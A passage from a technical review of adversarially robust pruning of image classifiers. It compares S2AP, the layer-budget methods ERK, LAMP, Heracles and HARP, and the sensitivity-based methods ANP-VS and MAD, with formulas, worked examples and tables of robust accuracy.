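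Even the remaining 0.7 points may not come from the mask, because S2AP's fine-tuning includes AWP. The ResNet-18 results at 95% sparsity suggest that AWP matters. S2AP's mask started out slightly worse than the original, but fine-tuning with AWP raised the S2AP network's robust accuracy by 1.1 points, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered the original network's by 0.8. These differences are not far above the spread, but they are what we would expect if AWP prevents overfitting during the 100 epochs of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the original masks with AWP as well would help separate the two effects, but that experiment is missing.

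Fine-tuning sometimes reduced robust accuracy on SVHN. For ResNet-18 with the original HARP mask at 90% sparsity, it fell from 49.0% before fine-tuning to 40.1% after, so the final SVHN figures are a poor measure of mask quality.

### Are flatness and stability the reason?

Earlier methods flattened the loss with respect to the weights. Bair, Yin and colleagues did this in *Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Pruning for Robust Sparse Networks* (2024) to make pruned networks tolerate natural variation in images, and Lee and colleagues built it into their ADMM method. Piras and colleagues compared perturbing the weights with perturbing the scores during the mask search. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, perturbing the scores gave masks 1.5 to 2.9 points more robust under AutoAttack at 8/255 before fine-tuning.

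However, comparing S2AP with weight perturbation overstates its benefit, because perturbing the weights was worse than perturbing nothing. With HARP at 80% sparsity, perturbing the weights gave 47.3%, compared with 48.9% for the original method and 49.6% for S2AP, which perturbs the scores. S2AP therefore gained only 0.7 points over the original method.

S2AP usually lowered both measures of sharpness, but sharpness did not predict robust accuracy well. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 with HARP at 90% sparsity was slightly sharper with S2AP at every perturbation size tested, yet its final robust accuracy rose by 0.7 points. The evidence for stability is weaker still. S2AP kept the masks of ResNet-18 and the wide network closer to their starting point, but for VGG-16 the original search was often more stable, especially at lower sparsity. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 nevertheless had the largest gains from S2AP's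 masks before fine-tuning, so S2AP can evidently find better masks without keeping them close to the first one.

### Cost and later work

S2AP adds little time to the search, because each batch already needs ten gradient computations for the attack and the perturbation adds one more. On a single GPU, the search took 3.96 hours instead of 3.27 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, an increase of 21%, and 17.11 hours instead of 15.08 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, an increase of 13%. Across seven settings, the increase ranged from 6% to 23%. Most of the percentages in the paper's appendix are slightly lower because they divide the extra time by S2AP's running time. Choosing γ can add far more time, since trying six values means running the search six times.

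S2AP came out as a preprint in October 2025, and co-author Pintor's CV still listed it as one in June 2026. *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (He and Chen, 2026) takes a related approach to natural image changes. It adds random noise to the mask and penalizes differences between the predictions of two noisy versions. Removing this penalty lowered the paper's measure of robustness from 74% to 68% on 100 face images that varied in ways such as the strength of a smile. He and Chen compared their method with HYDRA but not with S2AP, and did not test attacks.

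Pruning leaves fewer weights to perturb, which can make the perturbation too weak at high sparsity. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) therefore enlarges the perturbation as sparsity rises. S2AP uses the γ chosen at 90% sparsity for every level, including 99%, so its fine-tuning could have the same problem.

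## How much to remove from each layer

HYDRA's uniform budget, which keeps the same share of every layer, leaves very few weights in the small layers. Pruning them this heavily frees few weights for the large layers. Suppose a network has two layers, one with 1,728 weights and one with 2,359,296. At 99% sparsity, the network can keep 23,610 weights, and a uniform budget gives 17 of them to the small layer and 23,593 to the large one. If we leave the small layer unpruned, it keeps all 1,728 weights and the large layer still keeps 21,882, only 7% fewer than under the uniform budget.

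Removing the same fraction from every layer can severely damage the network, because later layers can't recover information that the first layer has dropped. Finding better fractions by hand is easy for two layers but hard for the 16 in VGG-16, because the best fraction for each layer depends on what the others keep. Researchers have either calculated the fractions with a formula or searched for them by measuring the pruned network.

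### Budgets from a formula

Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019), in *Rigging the Lottery*, introduced a formula called the Erdős–Rényi kernel (ERK), named after a model of random graphs. A convolutional layer with n input channels, m filters and a w-by-h grid has nmwh weights. ERK makes the number of weights it keeps proportional to the sum n + m + w + h, so the share it keeps is

$$a\ \propto\ \frac{n+m+w+h}{n\,m\,w\,h}$$

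The product grows much faster than the sum, so large layers keep a smaller share of their weights. In the two-layer example, suppose the small layer has 64 filters covering 3 colour channels and the large one has 512 filters covering 512 channels, all with 3-by-3 grids. Their dimensions sum to 73 and 1,030. ERK keeps 1,563 weights in the small layer, or 90%, and 22,047 in the large one, or 0.93%.

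(The original formula is one minus this fraction. Evci and colleagues apply it in one sentence to the number of remaining weights, which would favour large layers. *[Reproducibility Report] Rigging the Lottery* (2021) correctly gives it as a rule for sparsity.)

At the same sparsity, ERK needs more computation than uniform budgets because it keeps more of the weights in early layers. Those layers process larger inputs, so the network uses each of their weights more often. For a ResNet-50 at 90% sparsity on ImageNet, Evci's sparse training method reached 73.0% clean accuracy with ERK and 72.0% with uniform budgets, but the ERK network needed 24% of the dense model's computation, while the uniform one needed 10%.

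Lee, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Layer-adaptive sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning*, proposed a formula that looks at the weights themselves. Their method, LAMP, sorts each layer's weights from smallest to largest and gives weight number u the score

$$\mathrm{score}(u)=\frac{w_u^2}{\sum_{v\ge u}w_v^2}$$

The denominator covers the weight and all the larger ones in its layer, which are the weights still present when that weight is considered for removal. LAMP then removes the weights with the lowest scores across the whole network. Within a layer, the scores have the same order as the absolute values, so this is magnitude pruning in which the scores determine how many weights each layer loses.

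Suppose one layer has weights 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, another has weights 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and we want to keep four of the nine. Ranking all nine by size keeps 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and deletes the first layer. The LAMP scores are 1, 0.31 and 0.07 in the first layer and 1, 0.44, 0.25, 0.16, 0.10 and 0.06 in the second, so LAMP keeps two weights in each layer. The largest weight in a layer always scores 1, so no layer disappears unless we keep fewer weights than there are layers.

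The score comes from a bound on how much pruning one layer can change the network's output. For inputs of length at most one, the change is no larger than

$$\frac{\|W^{(i)}-\widetilde W^{(i)}\|_F}{\|W^{(i)}\|_F}\ \prod_{j}\|W^{(j)}\|_F$$

where W⁽ⁱ⁾ is the layer's weight matrix, W̃⁽ⁱ⁾ is its pruned version, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The product is the same whichever layer we prune, so only the relative change to the layer matters. Multiplying all the weights in a layer by ten leaves its LAMP scores unchanged, which removes one of the objections to comparing raw weight sizes between layers. The bound itself is very loose, since it multiplies the norms of all the layers.

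Neither formula uses images, labels or attacks, yet both worked well on ordinary networks. Lee and colleagues pruned EfficientNet-B0, a compact image classifier, to 1.44% of its weights on CIFAR-10, and it had 88.1% clean accuracy with LAMP and 77.8% with ERK. They also compared pruning VGG-16 in one step with pruning it gradually. With 1.15% of the weights left, gradual pruning added 41.6 points of clean accuracy under uniform budgets but only 1.1 points under LAMP. A sensible budget seems to prevent most of the damage that gradual pruning would otherwise repair.

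### Heracles

Zhao, Königl and Wressnegger's *Non-Uniform Adversarially Robust Pruning* takes robustness into account when setting the budgets. Its method, Heracles, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries out actions and adjusts its choices to earn a higher reward. The agent goes through the layers in order. For each one, it receives eleven numbers, such as the layer's dimensions and how much it has already pruned, and chooses the share of weights to keep. Heracles then removes the smallest weights. After the last layer, it measures the pruned network's clean accuracy and its robust accuracy under 10-step PGD on 5,000 images set aside from the CIFAR-10 training set. The reward is the sum of the two accuracies. The agent chooses randomly for 100 rounds and then learns for 300 more. Finally, HYDRA or ADMM prunes the network using the budgets the agent found.

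The budgets helped a lot when Zhao and colleagues pruned whole channels, but much less when they pruned single weights. With HYDRA and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the budgets raised robust accuracy from 45.7% to 47.1% at 90% sparsity and from 39.4% to 41.4% at 99% (10-step PGD, 8/255). With ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, robust accuracy fell from 46.8% to 46.5%.

Zhao and colleagues concluded that the best budget for single weights is often close to uniform, but this may reflect a problem with their search. They report that the agent could not explore successfully at 99% sparsity. The reward comes from a network that Heracles has pruned by magnitude and not fine-tuned. At this sparsity, such a network's accuracy is probably near chance whatever the budget, so the agent has little to learn from. They also limited every layer's share to between 0.5% and 50%, which ruled out keeping a small first layer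 whole.

### How HARP learns the budgets

Zhao and Wressnegger replaced the agent with gradient descent in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*. Their method, HARP, starts from an adversarially trained network with frozen weights and gives each weight a score, as HYDRA does. It also gives each layer l a single trainable number r⁽ˡ⁾, the quota, which sets the share of weights that the layer keeps:

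$$a^{(l)}=g(r^{(l)})=(1-a_{\min})\,\mathrm{sig}(r^{(l)})+a_{\min}$$

The sigmoid function sig turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so the share of weights kept in each layer always lies between a floor, a_min, and 1. The floor is a tenth of a_t, the target share for the whole network, so at 99% sparsity the target is 0.01 and the floor is 0.001. The floor is meant to stop HARP from removing a layer completely, but it barely protects small layers. For a layer of 1,728 weights, it amounts to fewer than two weights at 99% sparsity and less than one at 99.9%.

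HARP searches for the quotas r and the scores S that minimize

$$\min_{r,S}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}L_{\mathrm{robust}}(\theta\odot M,\ x+\delta,\ y)\Big]+\gamma\,L_{\mathrm{hw}}$$

$$L_{\mathrm{hw}}=\max\left\{\frac{\text{weights kept}}{a_t\cdot\text{all weights}}-1,\ 0\right\}$$

The mask M keeps the highest-scoring weights in each layer, as many as that layer's share allows. L_hw penalizes the network for exceeding the target number of weights. It is 1 if the network keeps twice the target and 0 once the network meets the target, so HARP can't lower the penalty by pruning further.

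Both gradients rely on the straight-through estimator. With θ̂ for the masked weights, they are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial S^{(l)}}\approx\frac{\partial L}{\partial\hat\theta^{(l)}}\odot\theta^{(l)}$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r^{(l)}}\approx\left\langle\frac{\partial L}{\partial\hat\theta^{(l)}}\odot\theta^{(l)}\right\rangle g'(r^{(l)})$$

The score gradient is the same as HYDRA's apart from the sign factor. The angle brackets combine all the score gradients in the layer into one number, presumably their sum, and g′ is the slope of g. In the linear classifier with weights 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, the score gradients at the start of the search were −0.05, −0.48 and −0.30. They add up to −0.83, so gradient descent would raise the quota and the layer would keep more weights.

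The size penalty, by contrast, favors lower shares. A layer's contribution to the total is its share times its size, so lowering its share by one percentage point reduces the penalty in proportion to the layer's size. In the two-layer example, the pressure to lower the share is 1,365 times as strong for the large layer as for the small one. Keeping a small layer therefore adds little to the penalty, and HARP can take this into account without a separate rule.

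HARP raises the penalty weight γ in steps. With a target of 99% sparsity, every layer of VGG-16 starts with a share of 10%, ten times the target of 1%, so L_hw is 9. Since γ is small at first, HARP mostly improves robustness. It then raises γ until the network meets the target, at about 0.11 in this example, and keeps γ there while the search continues. For VGG-16 at 99.9% sparsity, steps of 0.01 worked well, but steps of 1.0 limited the improvement in accuracy, and with steps of 0.001 the network never reached the target.

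The search and the fine-tuning take as many epochs as HYDRA's. The starting budgets hardly matter. Starting from ERK or LAMP budgets instead of uniform ones changed the final robust accuracy by at most 0.31 points (10-step PGD, 8/255, CIFAR-10).

### Quotas and scores tested separately

Zhao and Wressnegger also trained only the quotas or only the scores. When only the quotas are trained, the scores keep their starting values, which are based on the size of the weights, so this is magnitude pruning with learned quotas. When only the scores are trained, every layer keeps the same share. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 10-step PGD at 8/255. The dense VGG-16 had 47.6% and the dense ResNet-18 had 50.1%.

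| Network and sparsity | Quotas only | Scores only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 99% | 46.74% | 39.80% | 48.71% |
| VGG-16, 99.9% | 28.02% | 34.03% | 37.36% |
| ResNet-18, 99% | 46.64% | 43.69% | 50.36% |
| ResNet-18, 99.9% | 27.54% | 35.92% | 39.39% |

At 99% sparsity, choosing how many weights each layer keeps helped more than choosing which ones, by almost 7 points for VGG-16. At 99.9%, choosing which weights to keep helped more, possibly because a weight's size is a poor guide to whether to keep it when only one in a thousand remains.

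The reversal is less certain than it looks. HYDRA also combines learned scores with uniform budgets, but in the same paper it reached 20.6% with VGG-16 at 99.9% sparsity under the same attack, while HARP's scores alone reached 34.0%. At 99% sparsity, the two were within two points. Some difference in the set-up must explain the gap at 99.9%, and until we know what it is, we can't tell how much the learned scores contributed.

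The full HARP method also did well against AutoAttack, a stronger attack. At 8/255, VGG-16 pruned with HARP to 99% sparsity kept 42.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly above the dense model's 42.1%. HYDRA kept 36.2% and ADMM 32.2%. At 99.9% sparsity, HARP kept 32.2%, HYDRA 19.7%, and ADMM 16.3%.

The ablation used only PGD, and results on SVHN are a reason for caution about that attack. On a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and pruned to 99% sparsity, HARP had higher accuracy than HYDRA under 10-step PGD (57.8% vs. 49.1%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack (36.4% vs. 40.7%). Both attacks used a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the accuracies are averaged over the ten classes.

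### Formula budgets for HYDRA and ADMM

If the budgets matter so much, HYDRA and ADMM should improve with better ones. Zhao and Wressnegger gave both methods the shares calculated by ERK and LAMP. These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, again under 10-step PGD at 8/255:

| Method and budget | ResNet-18, 99% | ResNet-18, 99.9% | VGG-16, 99% | VGG-16, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM, uniform | 42.3% | 20.6% | 37.5% | 17.5% |
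| ADMM, ERK | 48.4% | 33.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |
| ADMM, LAMP | 48.3% | 34.1% | 46.4% | 32.4% |
| HYDRA, uniform | 45.8% | 26.3% | 41.5% | 20.6% |
| HYDRA, ERK | 49.2% | 35.1% | 45.1% | 34.3% |
| HYDRA, LAMP | 50.1% | 35.9% | 48.0% | 36.0% |
| HARP | 50.4% | 39.4% | 48.7% | 37.4% |

With VGG-16 at 99% sparsity, LAMP budgets raised HYDRA by 6.5 points, to within a point of HARP. They raised ADMM by almost 9 points, well above HYDRA with uniform budgets. The gap between ADMM and HYDRA shrank from 3.9 points to 1.6, so part of HYDRA's apparent advantage came from being less affected by a bad budget. The results also suggest that much better budgets exist at 99% sparsity than those Heracles found, which improved HYDRA by only 2 points on the same architecture.

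A network can fail when pruning leaves almost nothing in one layer. At 99.9% sparsity, BCS-P, a method that prunes during training, kept two of the 1,728 weights in VGG-16's first layer, and accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing. When BCS-P started from LAMP's budgets instead, it reached 43.8% clean accuracy and 30.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 (10-step PGD, 8/255).

ImageNet is an important exception. These are the robust accuracies for ResNet-50 under PGD at 4/255:

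| Sparsity | HYDRA, uniform | HYDRA, ERK | HYDRA, LAMP | HARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 23.3% | 21.0% | 20.7% | 27.1% |
| 99% | 12.4% | 10.6% | 9.7% | 14.7% |

Both formulas made HYDRA worse, while HARP's learned budgets still helped. One likely reason is the size of the last layer, which grows with the number of classes. This layer has about 5,000 weights in a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, so a rule that favours small layers protects it. But it has about two million in a ResNet-50 for ImageNet's thousand classes. By a rough calculation, ERK keeps 0.7% of them at 99% sparsity, less than the 1% that a uniform budget would keep.

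### Is a complex criterion worth the trouble?

In their benchmark, Piras and colleagues added the LAMP formula to magnitude pruning. LAMP takes barely more computation than sorting the weights, so the combined method needs very little computation. The figures are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Network and method | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
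| ResNet-18, magnitude | 39.69% | 37.57% | 30.04% |
| ResNet-18, magnitude with LAMP | 42.19% | 39.94% | 36.98% |
| VGG-16, magnitude | 35.54% | 32.47% | 27.52% |
| VGG-16, magnitude with LAMP | 40.12% | 37.81% | 33.07% |

At 99% sparsity, LAMP added 6.9 points for ResNet-18 and 5.6 for VGG-16. Each result was better than five of the ten published methods, and the ResNet-18 result was only 0.2 points below ADMM. HYDRA's search requires far more computation, but HYDRA was ahead of LAMP by only 1.8 points with ResNet-18 and 2.5 with VGG-16.

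Learned scores still helped in HARP's ablation at 99% sparsity, where combining them with learned quotas added 2.0 points for VGG-16 and 3.7 for ResNet-18. These gains are much smaller than the 7.6 points by which HYDRA beat magnitude pruning in Sehwag's original comparison, where both methods used uniform budgets. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the networks and training data were different. But a uniform budget probably exaggerates the benefit of a complicated criterion, because the criterion can make up for some of the damage the budget causes. Magnitude pruning with LAMP would be a fairer baseline for new methods, at least on CIFAR-10.

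LAMP also does strikingly well without any information about attacks. At 99% sparsity on CIFAR-10, most of the benefit of a good budget seems to come from keeping enough weights in the small layers. Normally trained networks need this too. When Zhao and Wressnegger pruned them to 99.9% sparsity, uniform budgets again did much worse than LAMP's. The case for using the robust loss to set budgets is stronger on ImageNet, where the formulas failed. Even there, the experiments don't show that the attacks were necessary, because nobody compared HARP's budgets with ones learned from the clean loss.

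### Which layers keep the most

At 99% sparsity, HARP keeps a larger share of the weights in VGG-16's first six layers and its last one, and takes most of the removed weights from the middle. The first six layers hold only about 8% of the network's convolutional weights, so keeping a larger share of them adds few weights to the total. LAMP and ERK also protect the first and last layers. When Lee and colleagues pruned an ordinary VGG-16 to 3.5% of its weights, LAMP kept about 79% of the first layer and 62% of the last, while ERK kept both whole. Ranking all the weights by size kept much of the last layer but quickly emptied the first.

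The methods differ more at extreme sparsity. LAMP tends to leave a similar number of weights in every layer. At 99.9% sparsity, this means it keeps more weights in the middle of VGG-16 than HARP does. Zhao and Wressnegger think HARP does better because it preserves more information at the input and output.

On ImageNet, HARP kept a larger share of ResNet-50's last layer than the formulas did, even though that layer is one of the largest in the network and the size penalty discourages keeping it. This supports the view that the output layer matters for reasons other than its size. The CIFAR-10 profiles can't settle this, because the layers at the ends of VGG-16 are also small, and the size penalty alone would favour keeping them.

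The pattern also depends on the architecture. At 90% sparsity, Heracles kept more of the early layers in VGG-16, but its budgets for ResNet-18 and a wide residual network were close to uniform. Residual networks have shortcuts that carry a signal around a block of layers, so a heavily pruned layer inside a block is less of a bottleneck. This may be why switching from uniform budgets to LAMP in HYDRA at 99% sparsity raised robust accuracy by only 4.2 points for ResNet-18, compared with 6.5 for VGG-16.

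## Scoring weights and filters by their sensitivity to attack

HYDRA and HARP learn their scores by gradient descent over many epochs. Another approach is to attack a trained network, measure how strongly each weight, filter or internal signal reacts, and use those measurements as the scores for pruning.

Sensitivity can mean two things, which lead to opposite pruning decisions. A filter whose output changes a lot under attack passes that change on to later layers, which is a reason to remove it. But a weight is worth keeping if removing it would sharply raise the robust loss. *Pruning for Robustness by Suppressing High Magnitude and Increasing Sparsity of Weights* (Cho, Ali and Bae, 2021) addresses the first kind of sensitivity by suppressing large weights to limit how far errors spread.

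The two measures differ for the linear classifier with weights 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5. With a budget of 0.3, the attack moves the three signals by 0.30, 0.24 and 0.15, while the weights contribute 0.05, 0.48 and 0.15 to the robust margin.

In this example, removing the signal that moves most is the reverse of magnitude pruning, because it deletes the largest weight first. The rule correctly deletes the 1.0 weight. If a second weight has to go, it deletes the 0.8 weight and leaves a margin of 0.15, whereas deleting the 0.5 weight would have left 0.48. Movement measures how much a signal helps the attacker but not how much it helps the classifier.

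### Distortion inside the network

*Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression* (Madaan, Shin and Hwang, 2019) argued that attacks succeed by distorting a network's latent features, the values its hidden units and channels compute. If any layer suppressed the distortion, the prediction would not change. The paper's method, ANP-VS, combines learned pruning masks with a penalty on distortion.

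Let z be the value of feature k in layer l on a clean image, and z̃ its value on the attacked version. The vulnerability of the feature is the average distance between them. The vulnerability of the network, V, averages this over the N features in each layer and then over the layers, leaving out the final outputs:

$$v_{lk}=\mathbb{E}\,|z_{lk}-\tilde z_{lk}|,\qquad V=\frac{1}{L-2}\sum_{l=1}^{L-2}\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{k=1}^{N_l}v_{lk}$$

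For example, if attacks move a feature from 2.0 to 2.6 on one image and from 1.0 to 0.8 on another, its vulnerability is 0.4.

Like the size of a weight, this measure depends on scale. Rescaling a ReLU unit can cut its vulnerability to a tenth without changing any prediction.

### Masks with probabilities

ANP-VS gives each channel a probability π of staying in the network and learns these probabilities during training. For every batch it draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes a mask value for channel k:

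$$m_k=\mathrm{sig}\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\,\log\frac{\pi_k\,u}{(1-\pi_k)(1-u)}\right)$$

If π is 0.9, the mask value exceeds one half whenever u is above 0.1, which happens in 90% of draws. A low temperature τ pushes the mask value towards 0 or 1. With τ at 0.1, u = 0.5 gives almost exactly 1, and u = 0.05 gives 0.0006. The mask value is a smooth function of π, so gradients reach π without a straight-through estimator.

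The method is Bayesian because π itself has a probability distribution. Training starts from a prior under which most channels are probably absent, and adjusts a second distribution q to fit the data. The masks maximize

$$\sum_n \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(y_n\mid \tilde x_n;\ \theta\odot M)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q\,\|\,\text{prior}\big]$$

The first term is the log-probability of the correct labels on attacked images, so it is high when the robust loss is low. The KL term pulls the channels towards absence, and a larger β gives a sparser network. (The published formula minimizes this expression, which must be a slip in the sign.)

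ANP-VS starts from an ordinary trained network. For each batch it attacks the masked network with PGD, updates the masks as above, and updates the weights by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta\odot M,\ x,\ y)+\lambda V\big]$$

where J is the classification loss on clean and attacked images and λ sets the strength of the vulnerability penalty.

Madaan and colleagues describe the masks as removing the most distorted features, but V appears only in the loss for the weights. The masks are trained on the robust loss and a term that encourages sparsity, so they can keep a badly distorted feature if removing it would raise the robust loss too much. This avoids the mistake in the linear example.

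### What ANP-VS achieved

The main experiment used VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The robust figures are for 40-step PGD with random restarts and a budget of 0.03, slightly below 8/255, and each is the mean of five runs.

| Method | Sparsity | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Vulnerability V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | 92.8% | 13.8% | 0.077 |
| Bayesian pruning on clean images | 75.9% | 92.9% | 14.3% | 0.037 |
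| Adversarial training | 0% | 87.5% | 49.9% | 0.050 |
| Adversarial training from a pretrained network | 0% | 87.5% | 52.3% | 0.041 |
| Adversarial training of a Bayesian network | 0% | 86.7% | 51.9% | 0.267 |
| ADMM | 75.0% | 78.2% | 47.4% | 0.034 |
| ANP-VS | 76.5% | 88.2% | 56.2% | 0.019 |

The pruned network was 6.4 points more robust than the dense one with standard adversarial training. The gain was 4.0 points over the dense network that also started from pretrained weights, which is a fairer comparison. ANP-VS was also more robust on CIFAR-100, with 22.4% robust accuracy at 66.8% sparsity, compared with 19.1% for the dense VGG-16 under the same attack. On MNIST, a pruned LeNet-5 reached 91.3% at 84.2% sparsity, compared with 88.0% for the dense model (40-step PGD, budget 0.3).

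Most of the gain came from the masks. On CIFAR-10, adding only the vulnerability penalty to adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 49.9% to 51.5%, while adding only the masks raised it to 55.6%. Combining the two added just 0.6 points to the masks-only result, less than that result's standard deviation. When Madaan and colleagues instead learned the masks on clean images and froze them before adversarial training, robustness barely improved and clean accuracy fell. The masks evidently had to adapt during adversarial training, although sampling them randomly may also have helped by limiting overfitting, as dropout does in ordinary training.

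The advantage over dense adversarial training lasted up to about 80% sparsity on both CIFAR datasets. Beyond that, clean and robust accuracy both fell.

It is uncertain how well the numbers would hold under other attacks. Raising PGD from 40 to 1,000 steps left robust accuracy at 56.2%, so the attack had converged, but this doesn't test whether a different attack would succeed. The paper has no AutoAttack results, and ANP-VS is not among the 26 methods that Piras and colleagues list in their survey.

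### Does low distortion mean robustness?

The table's last column gives little support to the idea that distortion is the main cause of vulnerability. Bayesian pruning on clean images halved V but raised robust accuracy by only half a point. ADMM had lower distortion than adversarial training but was less robust. The adversarially trained Bayesian network had five times the distortion of the ordinary adversarially trained one, yet was two points more robust.

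Pruning also lowers V automatically, because a removed feature has a distortion of zero and still counts in the average. If ANP-VS removed 76.5% of the features in every layer, the remaining features would have an average distortion of about 0.08, higher than the 0.050 in the dense adversarially trained network. This estimate is rough, because ANP-VS probably removed different fractions from different layers, but it means the pruned network's low V is not evidence that its remaining features are stable.

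A feature can have low distortion without being useful. For example, a feature that is always zero never changes under attack but gives the network no information. A useful score has to include the loss in some way, as the ANP-VS masks do.

### The cost of deleting a weight

The loss can enter a score directly through an estimate of how much it would change without the weight. For a small change Δw in the weights, a Taylor expansion gives

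$$\Delta L\approx g^{\top}\Delta w+\tfrac12\,\Delta w^{\top}H\,\Delta w$$

where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian. With g close to zero after training, deleting weight k alone costs ½Hₖₖwₖ², the rule that LeCun and colleagues called Optimal Brain Damage.

The other weights could also adjust to make up for the loss. The best adjustment minimizes ½ΔwᵀHΔw subject to Δwₖ = −wₖ. With a Lagrange multiplier λ, and eₖ for the vector with a one in position k and zeros elsewhere, the solution satisfies

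$$H\Delta w=-\lambda e_k\quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta w=-\lambda H^{-1}e_k,\qquad \lambda=\frac{w_k}{[H^{-1}]_{kk}}$$

Putting this back into the second-order term gives the cost

$$\Delta L=\frac{w_k^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{kk}}$$

Hassibi and colleagues named this version Optimal Brain Surgeon. If H is diagonal, the two costs are the same. They differ when weights interact.

Suppose two weights both equal 1 and carry nearly the same signal, so that each has a curvature of 2 and the off-diagonal entry of H is 1.8. Deleting one while the other stays fixed raises the loss by 1.0. If the other can adjust, it grows to 1.9 and compensates for most of the lost signal, so the loss rises by only 0.19. But deleting both raises the loss by 3.8, nearly twice the 2.0 given by adding the increases for deleting each weight with the other fixed. Ranking weights one at a time doesn't account for this interaction,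 and pruning at 90% sparsity deletes millions of weights at once.

For a whole set of deletions, the change in the weights is −w ⊙ (1 − m), and with no adjustment the cost is

$$\tfrac12\,[w\odot(1-m)]^{\top}H\,[w\odot(1-m)]$$

### Masking adversarial damage

Lee, Kim and Ro (2022), in *Masking Adversarial Damage*, used this formula to score weights under attack. They objected to applying the two older rules directly because those rules need a gradient near zero. An adversarially trained network still misclassifies about half of all attacked CIFAR-10 test images, and on such an image the gradient is not small. (The average gradient over the whole training set could still be close to zero if adversarial training had converged.)

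Their method, MAD, therefore looks for a nearby point where the loss on the attacked image is low. For each training example, it does the following:

1. Attack the image with PGD.
2. Find mask values between 0 and 1 that make the loss on the attacked image as low as possible, using 20 optimization steps.
3. Put this mask, m*, into the formula above to give every weight a saliency.

A mask fitted to one image overfits that image, so MAD averages the saliencies over all the images. It then deletes the weights with the lowest saliency across the whole network and trains the rest adversarially for 60 epochs.

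The mask m* shrinks the weights whose reduction repairs the prediction, so the score estimates how much the loss falls when they shrink, which is not quite what the derivation suggests. Suppose two weights of 0.5 don't interact and each has a curvature of 2. If m* leaves one at full size and multiplies the other by 0.2, their saliencies are 0 and 0.16. MAD then deletes the weight that m* left at full size and keeps the one that m* shrank.

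Lee, Kim and Ro interpret a high saliency as a sign that small changes in a weight easily flip predictions on attacked images, so adversarial training can gain robustness from that weight. This is plausible given the 60 epochs of training afterwards, but the second-order formula doesn't prove that these weights are worth retraining. Saliency also grows with the squared weight and the curvature, so part of its success may come from its resemblance to Optimal Brain Damage.

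### Making the curvature affordable

A convolutional layer with 512 filters and 512 input channels has 2.36 million weights, so its Hessian has about 5.6 trillion entries. At four bytes each, they would occupy 22 terabytes. MAD reduces this in three steps.

The method replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which needs only first derivatives. Each entry is the product of two weights' gradients, averaged over images.

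It then factors this matrix. The gradient for a weight that connects input j to output i is gᵢaⱼ, the loss gradient at the output times the value of the input. An entry of the Fisher matrix is therefore the average of four factors. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) treats the gradients and the inputs as independent, so that the average splits into two:

$$\mathbb{E}[g_i g_{i'}a_j a_{j'}]\ \approx\ \mathbb{E}[g_i g_{i'}]\ \mathbb{E}[a_j a_{j'}]=Z_{ii'}A_{jj'}$$

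In the example, Z is a 512-by-512 matrix and A is 4,608 by 4,608. Together they have 21.5 million entries, which take up 86 megabytes.

Finally, MAD sets the off-diagonal entries of Z to zero. Weights in the same filter can still interact, while weights in different filters cannot. Writing dᵢⱼ for wᵢⱼ(1 − m*ᵢⱼ), the saliency of a single weight becomes

$$S_{ij}=\tfrac12\,Z_{ii}\,d_{ij}\sum_{j'}A_{jj'}\,d_{ij'}$$

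The sum gives each weight its share of the interactions within its filter. Lee, Kim and Ro calculate that this last step cuts the computation by a factor equal to the square of the number of filters, about 262,000 here. But it also prevents MAD from detecting redundancy between filters, the kind that matters most for removing whole filters. FRE, a later method in the survey by Piras and colleagues, scores whole filters in a similar way.

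### Published results for MAD

Lee, Kim and Ro compared MAD with three earlier methods at 90% sparsity. These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Network | Dense model | Magnitude | ADMM | HYDRA | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 45.9% | 42.4% | 42.9% | 43.5% | 45.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 49.4% | 47.8% | 46.9% | 47.6% | 48.2% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 52.7% | 48.2% | 49.4% | 50.8% | 51.5% |

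MAD stayed within 1.2 points of the dense model on all three networks. It led the next-best method by 0.4 to 1.6 points, but no measure of spread was given. On SVHN, it was more robust than the dense models. For example, the pruned VGG-16 scored 50.8% and the dense one 48.5%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, MAD beat HYDRA by 0.9 to 2.7 points, although no network reached 18%. Both comparisons used the same attack and sparsity.

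Some of MAD's lead may come from how it divides pruning among layers. MAD ranks weights across the whole network, whereas the published versions of the other three methods remove the same share from every layer. Saliency in VGG-16 was highest in the first layers, so MAD would have kept more of the weights there, as HARP and LAMP do.

To test the ranking, Lee, Kim and Ro also removed weights at random and in reverse order. The results are for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, again under AutoAttack at 8/255:

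| Weights removed | 90% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest saliency | 45.1% | 35.0% |
| Random | 39.7% | 28.4% |
| Highest saliency | 38.7% | 30.1% |

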